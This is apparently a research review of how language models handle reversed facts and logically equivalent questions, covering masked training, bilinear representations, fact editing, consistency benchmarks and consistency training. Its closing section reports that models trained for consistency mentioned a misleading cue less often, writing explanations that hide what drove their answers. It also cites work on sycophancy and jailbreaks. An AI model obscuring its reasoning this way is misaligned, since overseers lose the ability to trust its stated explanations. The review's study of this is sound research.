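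Changing how a one-layer network encodes position affected its accuracy much as the theory predicts. With sequences of ten symbols, the network scored at least 98% in the trained order with every encoding method. In the reverse order, it scored 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the content. It scored 43.1% with the most common modern method, which rotates the vectors that determine attention, and 99.8% with a third method, which only adjusts attention according to distance.

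Even in this theory, a fact has two separate entries. Y(A, B) helps predict A from B, and Y(B, A) helps predict B from A. Next-token training on "A is B" increases only Y(B, A). Masked training increases both, because it sometimes hides A and sometimes B. Two word orders can therefore share an entry, but each direction of inference still needs its own.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, found that different relations can also share an entry. They trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about invented families, which stated some facts only in the form "A is the father of B". The question "Who is the son of A?" uses the converse relation but still goes from A to B, and the models answered more than 95% of such questions correctly in the best conditions. They were far less accurate when questions went from B to A, even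 for symmetric relations such as friendship. The models had evidently learned how "father" and "son" are related but lacked a usable link from B to A. For facts about jobs, which the training text stated in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

### Evidence for two entries after masked training

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Julian Coda-Forno, Jane Wang and Arslan Chaudhry looked inside models that had learned to answer reverse questions. They compared ordinary next-token prediction with two other training objectives, masked language modelling and decoder masking. Masked language modelling hides some words and uses attention in both directions to predict them. Decoder masking shows an ordinary left-to-right model a sentence with blanks, followed by the complete sentence, and trains it to predict the complete one. After "[blank] is B", for example, the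 model has to write "A is B", so it practises producing A after seeing B.

The researchers used four datasets. Simple Reversal has 40,000 statements about 1,000 invented entities. The other three come from the fine-tuning experiments described earlier: Nonsense Entities (the comparisons in nonsense words), Fictional Celebrity (the invented celebrities) and Semantic Structure (the hierarchy of categories). The training data included some facts in both directions, but it included the test facts only in the forward direction.

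Next-token prediction scored near zero on reverse questions in all four datasets, and both masked objectives did better. The table gives their accuracy on three datasets, along with the result when training hid other words but never A. That condition is not well defined for Semantic Structure.

| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Decoder masking | Either objective, A never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
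| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the objective only on Simple Reversal, where the researchers trained small networks from scratch. On the other datasets, masked language modelling used BERT-Large, with 340 million parameters, and decoder masking used Gemma-3, with four billion.

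The last column shows that the models had to be trained to predict A, and that having B beside A in the training text was not enough. For decoder masking, almost any training to predict A helped, but masked language modelling succeeded reliably on Simple Reversal only when training hid both A and B at times.

The same dependence appeared in the forward direction. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a masked language model on "A is B", hiding A and the relation but always leaving B visible. The model then scored 0% when asked for B. If learning to predict A from B created a two-way link, the model should have been able to get from A to B. It may also have failed because it never learned to produce B as an answer, which is how the researchers interpret the result.

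The successful models had learned more than a loose association between two names, because they gave a name's trained partner only when the wording made it the correct answer. After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", for example, they never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp".

To test whether a model stores a fact and its reverse as one entry, the researchers recorded the activity of feed-forward neurons at the point where the model produces its answer. If the two shared an entry, their patterns of activity should be closer to each other than to those of unrelated facts. The researchers compared patterns by cosine distance, which depends on the angle between them, and averaged it over 20 facts. Under both masked objectives, the patterns for a fact and its reverse were far apart. With masked language modelling, they were about as far apart as the patterns for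 unrelated facts.

A regular step could still connect two distant patterns, just as the step from "man" to "woman" resembles the step from "king" to "queen" in some models' representations of words. To test for this, Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the pattern for each reversed fact from the pattern for the original, then trained a linear classifier to distinguish these differences from the differences between two separate facts. With decoder masking, the classifier could not tell reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source entity.

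Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that the models store two entries for each fact, because the two directions are not close together and no common "reverse this fact" step connects them. They note that the classifier could detect only linear structure, so a systematic nonlinear mapping might still exist.

### How much the internal measurements can show

The distances are weak evidence on their own, because a model's activity should differ when it is about to answer "Pfeiffer" rather than "Cruise", even if both answers come from one record. Coda-Forno and colleagues reply that the two directions of a unified fact should still be closer together than unrelated facts are. That is plausible for neurons that retrieve the fact, but less so for neurons that prepare the answer.

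The classifier can also miss some linear rules. Suppose a fact has the internal state (5, 1) and reversing it swaps the two numbers, giving (1, 5). The difference is (4, −4). For a second fact with the state (2, 6), the reverse is (6, 2) and the difference is (−4, 4). The same linear operation reverses both facts, but the differences cancel out, so the original and reversed states have the same average. Logistic regression, the classifier in this test, finds no useful direction when two equally large groups have the same average. The test can therefore rule out a shift that is the same for every fact, but not every linear way of reversing a fact.

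The two analyses also disagree about how the models organise facts. The distances suggest that facts about the same entity cluster more strongly with decoder masking, while the researchers conclude from the classifier that masked language modelling organises facts more strongly by entity. The tests in which training never hid A or B are firmer evidence, because they show directly that training in one direction did not teach the models the other.

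### One matrix for both directions

In *Bilinear Representation Mitigates Reversal Curse and Enables Consistent Model Editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found signs of a shared representation in models that learned from complete families. They invented 1,000 families of ten people. For half of the families, the training text stated all 36 relationships, such as husband, mother and son. For the other half, it left out the father and mother relationships, which the model then had to supply. For example, a model that had learned "Ebony son Julian", meaning that Ebony's son is Julian, had to complete "Julian mother".

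The researchers trained 27 networks with 206 million parameters each on next-token prediction, varying the strength of weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero during training. All 27 networks answered every training question correctly. Those trained with little weight decay all did poorly on the missing parents. Of those trained with more, some still failed, while others were almost perfect.

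To find out how the successful models represented relationships, Kim and colleagues tested a bilinear score,

score(s, o) = sᵀ M o

where s and o are the vectors that represent two people, M is a matrix for one relation, and ᵀ (transpose) turns a column into a row. A high score means that the relation holds between s and o.

Suppose Ann is married to Bob and Cat to Dan, with the vectors Ann = (1, 0), Bob = (0, 1), Cat = (−1, 0) and Dan = (0, −1). Let the matrix for "husband" have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). The score is the first number in the vector of the person in the question times the second number in the proposed husband's vector. Transposing the matrix swaps its rows and columns, giving the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0). The score is now the second number in the vector of the person in the question times the first number in the proposed wife's vector.

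| Question | Proposed answer | Matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's husband | Bob | Original | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Ann's husband | Dan | Original | 1 × (−1) = −1 |
| Bob's wife | Ann | Transpose | 1 × 1 = 1 |
| Bob's wife | Cat | Transpose | 1 × (−1) = −1 |

The matrix contains only the relation. The fact that Ann is married to Bob is stored in how their two vectors match. Both questions use the same vectors, so this is one way a model could store a fact once.

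Kim and colleagues fitted such matrices to the internal states of their models for 125 families and tested them on 125 others. In a model that could supply the missing parents, the matrices identified the right person more than 95% of the time in the middle layers. A method that used the family and the relation but not the person in the question would be right one third of the time. In a model that could not supply the missing parents, accuracy stayed low in every layer.

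In the successful model, the transpose of the matrix for "husband" also worked for "wife", but this adds little evidence. The true "wife" facts are the true "husband" facts with the names swapped, so the best-fitting matrix for one is automatically the transpose of the best-fitting matrix for the other. Multiplying the matrices for "mother" and "husband" is a more informative test. The product identified fathers, which the fitting procedure does not guarantee.

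Simpler structures did not fit. A constant shift from one person's vector to the other's worked only for husbands and wives. A model can therefore reverse many relations without representing each as a fixed shift. This is another reason to interpret a test for such a shift cautiously, although Coda-Forno and colleagues tested for a shift between two facts rather than two people.

### Changing one direction of a fact

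Changing a fact can show whether two correct answers have a common source. In the library with two card catalogues, a visitor finds the same shelf number whether they look up a book by author or by title. They can tell that the number is recorded twice only when the librarian changes one card and the other stays the same.

Kim and colleagues made such changes by picking a woman whose husband the model knew and training the model to name another member of the family instead. They adjusted only the output weights of one layer's feed-forward part. Then they asked the model for the new husband's wife, his children, and the children's father. They repeated this with 50 facts per model, trying each of the 12 layers.

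The edit succeeded almost every time in both kinds of model. The related answers usually changed too in models that could supply the missing parents, but almost never in the others. Both kinds had answered questions about these husbands and wives perfectly before the edit, because the training text had stated both directions. The edit's effect on related answers therefore distinguished models that linked the two directions from models that stored them separately, while accuracy on these facts did not.

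The edits also did more than associate two names. Linking a woman with a new husband might be enough to make the model name her as his wife, but it would not by itself make him the father of her children. In the small example, changing Ann's vector from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) both makes Dan her husband and makes her one of Dan's wives. Edits spread best when Kim and colleagues changed layers 1 to 4, before the middle layers where the bilinear structure was strongest. This suggests that the edits changed how the model represented the people rather than a final answer.

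Across models, the accuracy of the bilinear matrices explained 93.9% of the variation in how well edits spread. Some of this fit may come from the gap between models that nearly always succeeded and models that nearly always failed. Weight decay could also have affected both measures, so the correlation does not prove that the bilinear structure caused edits to spread. A stronger test would be to disrupt that structure in a successful model and check whether edits stop spreading.

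Edits to masked diffusion models had a very different result. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, changed facts in LLaDA and Dream, which had learned from ordinary text instead of a closed set of families. The table shows how often the models' answers to reverse questions matched the new fact, and its first row gives the score before any edit.

| Edit | LLaDA | Dream |
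|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| Forward direction only | 22.5% | 20.1% |
| Both directions | 42.0% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, fitted to varied versions of the statement | 63.2% | 83.6% |

The forward edit worked about 95% of the time on the edited statement in both models but had almost no effect on reverse questions, so Guo and colleagues had to install the reverse direction separately. Jeon and colleagues' one-layer theory predicts this, because teaching a model to predict B from A changes Y(B, A) but not Y(A, B).

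Guo and colleagues also traced how these models look up a fact. The first attention layer combines the wording of the relation with the name in the question, and the next few feed-forward layers use the result as a cue. The lookup therefore starts from A for a forward question and from B for a reverse one. The researchers measured how strongly different questions activated the edited association in LLaDA. Reworded forward questions reached about 61% of full strength, but reverse questions reached only 8%. After the researchers added a reverse association, reverse questions reached 56%.

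One exception was a test that asked the models to judge the reversed fact. After a forward edit alone, scores on this test rose from 30.6% to 38.9% in LLaDA and from 18.2% to 32.1% in Dream. If the question names both A and B, a model can check the statement in the forward direction, as it can when a multiple-choice question lists the options.

A model may store a fact only once even when an edit in one direction fails to spread to the other, because the two directions may start from separate cues that lead to the same record. The editing method that Guo and colleagues used attaches a new answer to a particular cue, so it could miss a record that both directions use at a later stage. However, a form of fine-tuning that limits how far the weights can move did not help either, and reduced accuracy on reverse questions by about two percentage points in both models.

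### One person in two roles

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Boshi Wang and Huan Sun suggest that ordinary training might store the two directions of a fact separately because a transformer represents a person differently when reading the name and when predicting it. In "Tom's wife is Mary", the model recognises Tom in its lower layers and forms a prediction of Mary in its upper layers. When asked who Mary's husband is, it has to recognise Mary instead. If its representation of Mary as an input has no connection to its representation of her as an answer, learning to predict Mary from Tom doesn't help it answer the reverse question. Cognitive scientists call the task of connecting such separate pieces of information the binding problem.

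Wang and Sun tested this by removing names. They gave each entity a single learned vector and trained ordinary transformers to predict the second entity in a fact from the first. Some entities appeared in both directions, so the models could learn the rule, while others appeared in only one. On the missing directions, the models scored between 0.81 and 0.98, where 1 means the model always ranked the right answer first. When the researchers replaced each vector with a two-token name, accuracy fell to 0.0%, regardless of network depth.

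Their architecture that predicts internal representations instead of words restored much of this ability while still using names. It compares each prediction with the representations the model forms when it reads names. Training then pushes the two roles towards the same representation.

Similar names cause the entanglement that still limited this architecture. Let α and β be the neuron activities that two names produce, and let g and h be the changes that training calls for in the two people's representations. If nothing else in the layer changes, the update to the first person is proportional to

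‖α‖² g + (α · β) h

If α = (1, 1, 0) and β = (0, 1, 1), this is 2g + h, so the first person's representation also receives part of the change meant for the second. In deeper versions of the special architecture, accuracy fell almost to zero when 20 people shared each first or last name. A memory layer that stores different names almost separately greatly improved accuracy, but it did not help ordinary transformers, so overlapping names are only part of the problem.

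The binding account also suggests that a shared bilinear structure must represent a person with the same vector in the question and in the answer. In the example of the two couples, this is the only reason that changing Ann's vector changes the answers in both directions. If the model had one vector for Ann in the question and another for Ann as the answer, changing the first would affect only questions asking who her husband is. Wang and Sun did not edit facts in their models, so their evidence for a shared representation comes from the architecture's design and accuracy.

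### Whether the findings conflict

The studies reach different conclusions about different models, and they measure different things.

| Study | What the models learned from | Models | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coda-Forno and colleagues | Separate facts, some in both directions | Small networks, BERT-Large (340 million parameters), Gemma-3 (4 billion) | Distances and a linear classifier | No sign of a shared entry |
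| Kim and colleagues | Complete and incomplete families | Networks with 206 million parameters | Bilinear matrices and edits | Shared structure in models that reverse |
| Guo and colleagues | Ordinary text, then one edited fact | LLaDA (8 billion) and Dream (7 billion) | Edits | Forward edits do not reach reverse questions |
| Wang and Sun | Random pairs of entities | GPT-2-style networks and a special architecture | Accuracy with and without names | Reversal when both roles share a representation |

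The clearest disagreement is over ordinary transformers, which reversed facts about named people almost perfectly in Kim and colleagues' experiments but never did in Wang and Sun's. Differences in the training text probably explain much of this. Kim and colleagues put all of a family's facts in one document and repeated the document with the facts in 1,000 different orders. The ten relatives shared a middle and last name, so the model had only a few people to choose from. Strong weight decay was also necessary, though not always sufficient. Wang and Sun paired tens of thousands of entities at random, so there was no family structure to help the model.

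The family data also meet Coda-Forno and colleagues' condition that a model must be trained to predict A. Before being tested on Julian's mother, the model has learned to produce Ebony's name in "Cody wife Ebony". A sentence about Julian may also come just before one that begins with Ebony. These models' success therefore does not show that stating a fact once, in one order, would be enough.

Model size does not explain the pattern. The clearest sharing appeared in networks with 206 million parameters, while edits failed to spread in models about 40 times larger. But the larger models were also trained on different text with a different objective, so the comparison does not show that size prevents sharing.

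The measurements are consistent with a fact being stored either once or twice. Coda-Forno and colleagues examined a model's state as it was about to answer, while Kim and colleagues examined its representations of the people. A model could use one representation of each person and still have very different states when it was about to name one or the other. The failed edits in masked diffusion models are better evidence of separate entries than distances between representations would be. Nobody has reported a similar editing test on the models that Coda-Forno and colleagues trained.

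A researcher could run this test on the Gemma-3 model trained with decoder masking, which answered 45% of the reverse questions about celebrities. The researcher would choose facts that the model already answers in both directions, edit the model to name a new composer for a work in one direction only, and then ask the question in the other direction. Checking unrelated facts would show whether the edit had caused general damage, and trying the edit at several layers would reduce the risk of missing a shared representation. If the answer in the other direction also changed, the model would have a shared representation that the distances did not reveal. If that answer stayed the same whichever layer the researcher edited, the case that the model stores the fact twice would be much stronger.

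## Whether newer models, written reasoning and consistency training change the evidence

A model can become more consistent without changing how it computes each token. It may write out intermediate steps and base its answer on them, or its training may have rewarded matching answers to related questions. In either case, its consistency is weaker evidence that the same internal computation produces both answers.

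### Six ways to rewrite a question

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, generated 350 families of logic questions, each with a base question and four rewritten versions. One base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining now, and asks whether the ground is wet. They used six kinds of rewriting:

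- **Contrapositive:** "if P then Q" becomes "if not Q then not P", as in "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- **Double negation:** the question gains two negatives that cancel out, as in "Is it not the case that the ground is not wet?"
- **De Morgan:** "not both P and Q" becomes "not P or not Q".
- **Quantifier rewrite:** a statement about "all" becomes one about "none" or "some", as when "all cats are mammals" becomes "no cat is not a mammal".
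- **Negation flip:** the question asks for the opposite, so the right answer changes from yes to no.
- **Passive voice:** the wording changes but the logical structure does not.

A family counts as consistent only if the model gets all five versions right. The table shows the consistency score, accuracy on the base questions, and the scores for two of the rewritings.

| Model | Base question | All five versions | Contrapositive | Double negation |
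|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini got only four base questions wrong, so at least 76 of its 290 contrapositive pairs (26%) were violations. But these pairs are more like inverse pairs than swapped pairs. With the original rule, a model can go straight from "it is raining" to "the ground is wet", while the contrapositive requires it to reason backwards from the rule's conclusion. It may fail at this extra step even if it uses the same procedure for everything else.

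### Agreement and accuracy

A score that counts a pair only when both answers are right mixes accuracy with consistency. Suppose two models each get both questions right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no pairs. In the other 20 pairs, the first model gets both questions wrong and the second gets exactly one right. Both models score 80%, but the first never contradicts itself, while the second contradicts itself in 20 pairs. The second model is also more accurate, answering 90% of the questions correctly compared with 80% for the first.

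GPT-5.4's results on quantifiers show why the distinction between wrong and inconsistent answers matters. With high reasoning effort, it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of 250 quantifier questions, and its score for whole families fell from 92% to 20%. If it gave this answer to all five versions in a family, it would be wrong but consistent. This can have happened in at most five families, because one of the five versions received the answer only five times. At least 35 of the 40 failed families therefore contained conflicting answers.

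The scores for individual rewritings probably count matching answers, including matching wrong ones, although Gu and Chen describe them as the share of families in which the base question and the rewritten one are both right. Under that definition, GPT-5.4 with high reasoning could score at most 89.1% on double negation, because it got at least 38 of the 350 questions wrong, but the table gives 95.4%.

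Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, avoid the problem by counting pairs with two right answers, two wrong answers and one of each separately. Their questions describe a line of people through statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The equivalent version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles them. For yes-or-no questions,

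accuracy = both right + ½ (one right)

agreement = both right + both wrong

The table shows results for GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The last two columns follow from the published accuracy and agreement.

| Reasoning effort | Agreement, 4 to 1,024 people | Agreement, 2,048 people | Both right, 2,048 people | Both wrong, 2,048 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 47.5% | 13.0% |
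| Low | 96.0% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 32.5% |
| Medium | 98.4% | 68.5% | 57.5% | 11.0% |
| High | 99.4% | 67.0% | 63.0% | 4.0% |

For the longest lines, GPT-5.4's answers were most often consistent at low effort, but only because it got both questions wrong in a third of the pairs. The drop from the shorter lines is not purely an effect of length, since Jiang and Zhai also changed how they chose which statements to turn around. Correct answers don't prove that the model reconstructed the line, because the person at the front appears in only one statement, which is enough to identify them.

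A fixed preference for yes or no can also produce agreement. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". Each model's score was the lower of its accuracies on questions whose correct answer is yes and on those whose correct answer is no. A model that always answers yes scores zero, even though it never contradicts itself on equivalent questions with the same answer. Only nine of the 29 models scored above chance.

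Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between two ways of negating the same question, such as "Is it incorrect that...?" and "Is it not correct that...?" Part of this gap may arise because English speakers often use the second form when they expect the answer yes.

### What written steps do to the inference

A language model produces each token with one forward pass, a single run through its layers. If it writes intermediate steps, later passes can use them. A model might begin its answer to 58 + 37 by writing "This is the same as 37 + 58". It then continues from text similar to the text in the 37 + 58 case, so its two answers can match even if a single forward pass treats the two orders differently. Written column addition also makes each pass easier, because the model has to add only two digits and a carry it has already written.

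Written steps can help with reversed facts too. When asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model could list actors and recall each one's mother until it reaches Tom Cruise. This requires recalling the fact only in the forward direction, from son to mother. Once the model has written that Cruise's mother is Pfeiffer, the fact is in context, where models usually reverse facts easily.

Consistency achieved through written reasoning is still evidence of a procedure. A model that reliably carries out column addition in writing can add numbers of many lengths, and it may use the same written method whichever order the numbers are in. But the model carries out this procedure by writing and rereading, so consistent final answers provide little evidence of what it computes in one forward pass.

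Jiang and Zhai sent some prompts to GPT-5.4 twice without changes, the kind of control that a test of swapped sums needs. Without reasoning, the model gave matching answers to identical prompts 90.3% of the time and to equivalent prompts 79.2% of the time. With medium reasoning effort, the figures were 98.8% and 98.4%. Written reasoning therefore removed almost all of the extra disagreement from rewording.

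Written steps do not always have this effect. A prompt to think step by step raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on Gu and Chen's families by only 1.4 points. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B to reason step by step about problems with several rules. When the researchers rewrote the rules in equivalent forms, the models changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems, about 20 points more than when the researchers repeated the original problems. The models may have misread the rewritten rules before they began to reason. The rewritten problems may also be harder and so produce less stable answers, which repeating the originals would not reveal.

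A researcher can separate the two sources of consistency in three ways:

- **Leave no room for steps.** The model has to give its answer as the first token, and the researcher checks that it did. A short limit is not enough. Jiang and Zhai allowed Gemma-4-31B only 20 tokens, but for lines of 128 people it began to reason instead of answering on 84% of the equivalent prompts.
- **Interrupt the steps.** The researcher stops the model after each written step and asks for the final answer. If it already answers 95 to both 37 + 58 and 58 + 37 before writing anything, the agreement does not depend on the steps.
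- **Change a step.** After the model writes "7 + 8 = 15, carry 1", the researcher changes the carry to 0 and lets the model continue. An answer of 85 would show that it used the written carry. An answer of 95 would mean that it corrected the mistake or obtained the answer some other way.

The first two tests measure what the model can do without its written steps, and the third measures whether the model uses those steps. None of the three locates a shared computation inside a forward pass. Doing so still requires an intervention, such as copying the carry between the two orders.

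### Training on consistent preferences

Some measures of consistency can be used without knowing the right answers. *Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) defines three for models that compare items, such as two summaries of an article. Commutativity is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the same item whichever comes first. Negation invariance is the share of comparisons in which the model reverses its choice when the question asks for the opposite. Transitivity is the share of small groups of items without circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Later work on logical consistency uses similar measures, and the paper cites earlier tests of symmetry and transitivity from 2019 and 2020.

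To test whether training improves these scores, the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on human comparisons of summaries after reversing 10% of the labels to simulate mistakes. They then ranked the summaries, used the ranking to remove contradictions and add comparisons, and trained the model on the revised data.

| Training data | Commutativity | Negation invariance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 63.8% |
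| Comparisons with 10% of labels reversed | 88.4% | 61.0% |
| Comparisons without contradictions | 91.2% | 60.8% |
| The same, plus negated comparisons | 90.5% | 87.9% |

Most of the improvement in commutativity came from ordinary training on the task, even with contradictory labels. Negation invariance did not improve until the training included negated questions. If the model had used one internal ranking for both kinds of question, improving that ranking should have helped with both. But the model may have had a usable ranking and misinterpreted the negated questions, so the result does not prove that it used separate mechanisms.

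### LoGIST and untrained logical forms

Transfer to forms not included in training is better evidence of something shared. Liu, Dong and colleagues tested for this transfer with LoGIST, a method that gives a language model extra information about the logic of a problem. A program first turns the problem into a decision diagram, a chart of true-or-false choices that is the same for all equivalent versions. A small network then converts the diagram into a vector, which the language model can use through added attention layers.

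The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,500 problems whose rules all had the form "if P then Q". They tested it on 900 new problems and on equivalent versions in forms it had not been trained on, such as material implication, which turns "if P then Q" into "not P, or Q". The table shows how often the model's answer changed between a problem and its equivalent version. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

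| Rewriting | Worked solutions | Worked solutions with LoGIST | GRPO | GRPO with LoGIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material implication | 25.7% | 20.1% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| Double negation | 18.4% | 14.2% | 32.5% | 20.1% |
| De Morgan | 17.9% | 13.1% | 34.7% | 22.4% |
| Mixed | 19.0% | 15.8% | 37.1% | 16.6% |

LoGIST reduced inconsistency in every case, and the training rewarded correct answers rather than agreement between answers. The reductions were largest with GRPO, partly because models trained with GRPO were much less consistent to begin with than models trained on worked solutions.

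However, the model received the same vector for both versions, so it did not have to discover the equivalence itself. The diagram also contains the answer. It starts with the statement that the question asks about. In one example, that statement is that Aurora contributes to film preservation, and the "no" branch leads straight to "false", so the premises already imply that she does. The model evidently could not read the answer from the diagram reliably, since its accuracy with GRPO and LoGIST was only 65–73%. Even so, a shared hint can make two answers match whether or not the model reasons about both problems in the same way.

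The size of the gains fits this explanation. On material implication with GRPO, LoGIST raised agreement by 18 points but average accuracy on the two versions by less than 4. Pairs with exactly one right answer always disagree, so the published figures imply that both answers were wrong in the same way in between 1% and 15% of pairs without LoGIST and between 15% and 21% with it.

Two controls show that the model used the logical content of the vector. Giving it the diagram as text instead made its answers to the mixed problems slightly less consistent. In a smaller Qwen model, a vector from an untrained network improved accuracy very little. LoGIST is therefore good evidence that a common signal can make answers more consistent across new forms, but weak evidence that the language model developed a common procedure.

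### Agreement without a common procedure

Jiang and Zhai found transfer without such a signal. They used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on 19 relations, such as "taller than", and tested it on 12 others, where agreement rose from 60.0% to 83.5%. The model is unlikely to have learned each new pair separately, so it probably learned something general about ordering.

Better accuracy alone could explain almost all of this rise in agreement. Before training, accuracy was 61.4% on the original questions and 60.2% on their equivalents. If the two answers were independent, they would agree 52.3% of the time (0.614 × 0.602 + 0.386 × 0.398). After training, the accuracies were 87.6% and 83.7%, so independent answers would agree 75.3% of the time. Actual agreement was about 8 points higher than these figures both before and after training. The calculation is rough because it averages over relations and lengths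 of different difficulty, but it provides no evidence that the two answers became more closely linked.

The reward also included a bonus for agreement, which had no effect because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group of answers to the same prompt. With only yes and no as possible answers, the bonus changed the gap between two rewards, and the rescaling removed that change. In a revised version where the bonus could have an effect, it raised agreement by 1.8 points in one run and 0.2 in another, both within the variation between runs.

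Direct training for agreement transferred even less. Jiang and Zhai gave the same model worked examples and penalised it for giving different answers to equivalent questions. Its agreement reached 100% on the relations it had practised, but on "in front of" and "behind", which it had not practised, agreement was 58.3%, compared with 57.3% before training. Perfect consistency on the practised relations therefore did not show that the model had a procedure that worked for other relations.

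An objective that rewards only agreement has a simple loophole. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines consistency training as training for similar outputs, or similar internal representations, across related inputs without labelled right answers. In a simple case, training minimises the average of

d(f(x₁), f(x₂))

where f(x₁) and f(x₂) are the outputs for two versions of a question and d measures how much they differ. A model that says yes to everything brings this to zero. Practical methods usually add another goal, such as keeping the model close to its earlier answers.

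When Jiang and Zhai switched off four attention heads in Qwen3-8B, the model became more consistent because it lost information about the question. Agreement rose from 81% to 93%, but the share of pairs with two right answers stayed at about 52%. The whole increase came from pairs with two wrong answers, which rose from 28.5% to 41%.

Even when the answers are right, training can produce agreement by repairing separate mechanisms. In the machine with two adders, one adder drops the carry when the smaller number comes first. Training could fix that adder and remove every violation, but the machine would still have two adders. This may be what happens when training fixes a model's failure to recall facts in reverse, since *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* found no sign of a shared entry behind a fact and its reverse.

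Different kinds of consistency training can also produce similar behaviour through different changes inside the model. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) trained models to ignore a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. One method matched the model's outputs with and without the suggestion, and the other matched its internal activity. Both reduced the suggestion's influence about equally, but the researchers found evidence that they changed the models differently. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) also found that the two approaches worked differently inside the model.

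A model's written reasoning may not reveal whether it uses the same procedure for both versions of a question. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained two models to give the same response with and without a misleading cue. When the cue still changed an answer, the models mentioned it less often than they had before training. A model can therefore learn to write an explanation that fits both versions of a question but omits what determined its answer to one of them.

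*Position* (2026) proposes consistency across related inputs as a general training objective. If developers adopt it, consistent answers will become weaker evidence of a shared procedure, because training will have selected for them directly. Inconsistent answers will remain informative, especially when questions are rewritten in ways the training did not cover.

A researcher could test what consistency training changes by training a model to agree on swapped sums and running the carry-copying test before and after. If violations disappear and a carry copied from one order begins to affect the answer in the other, training has probably created a shared step. If violations disappear but the copied carry still has no effect, the model has probably learned to agree without a shared step.
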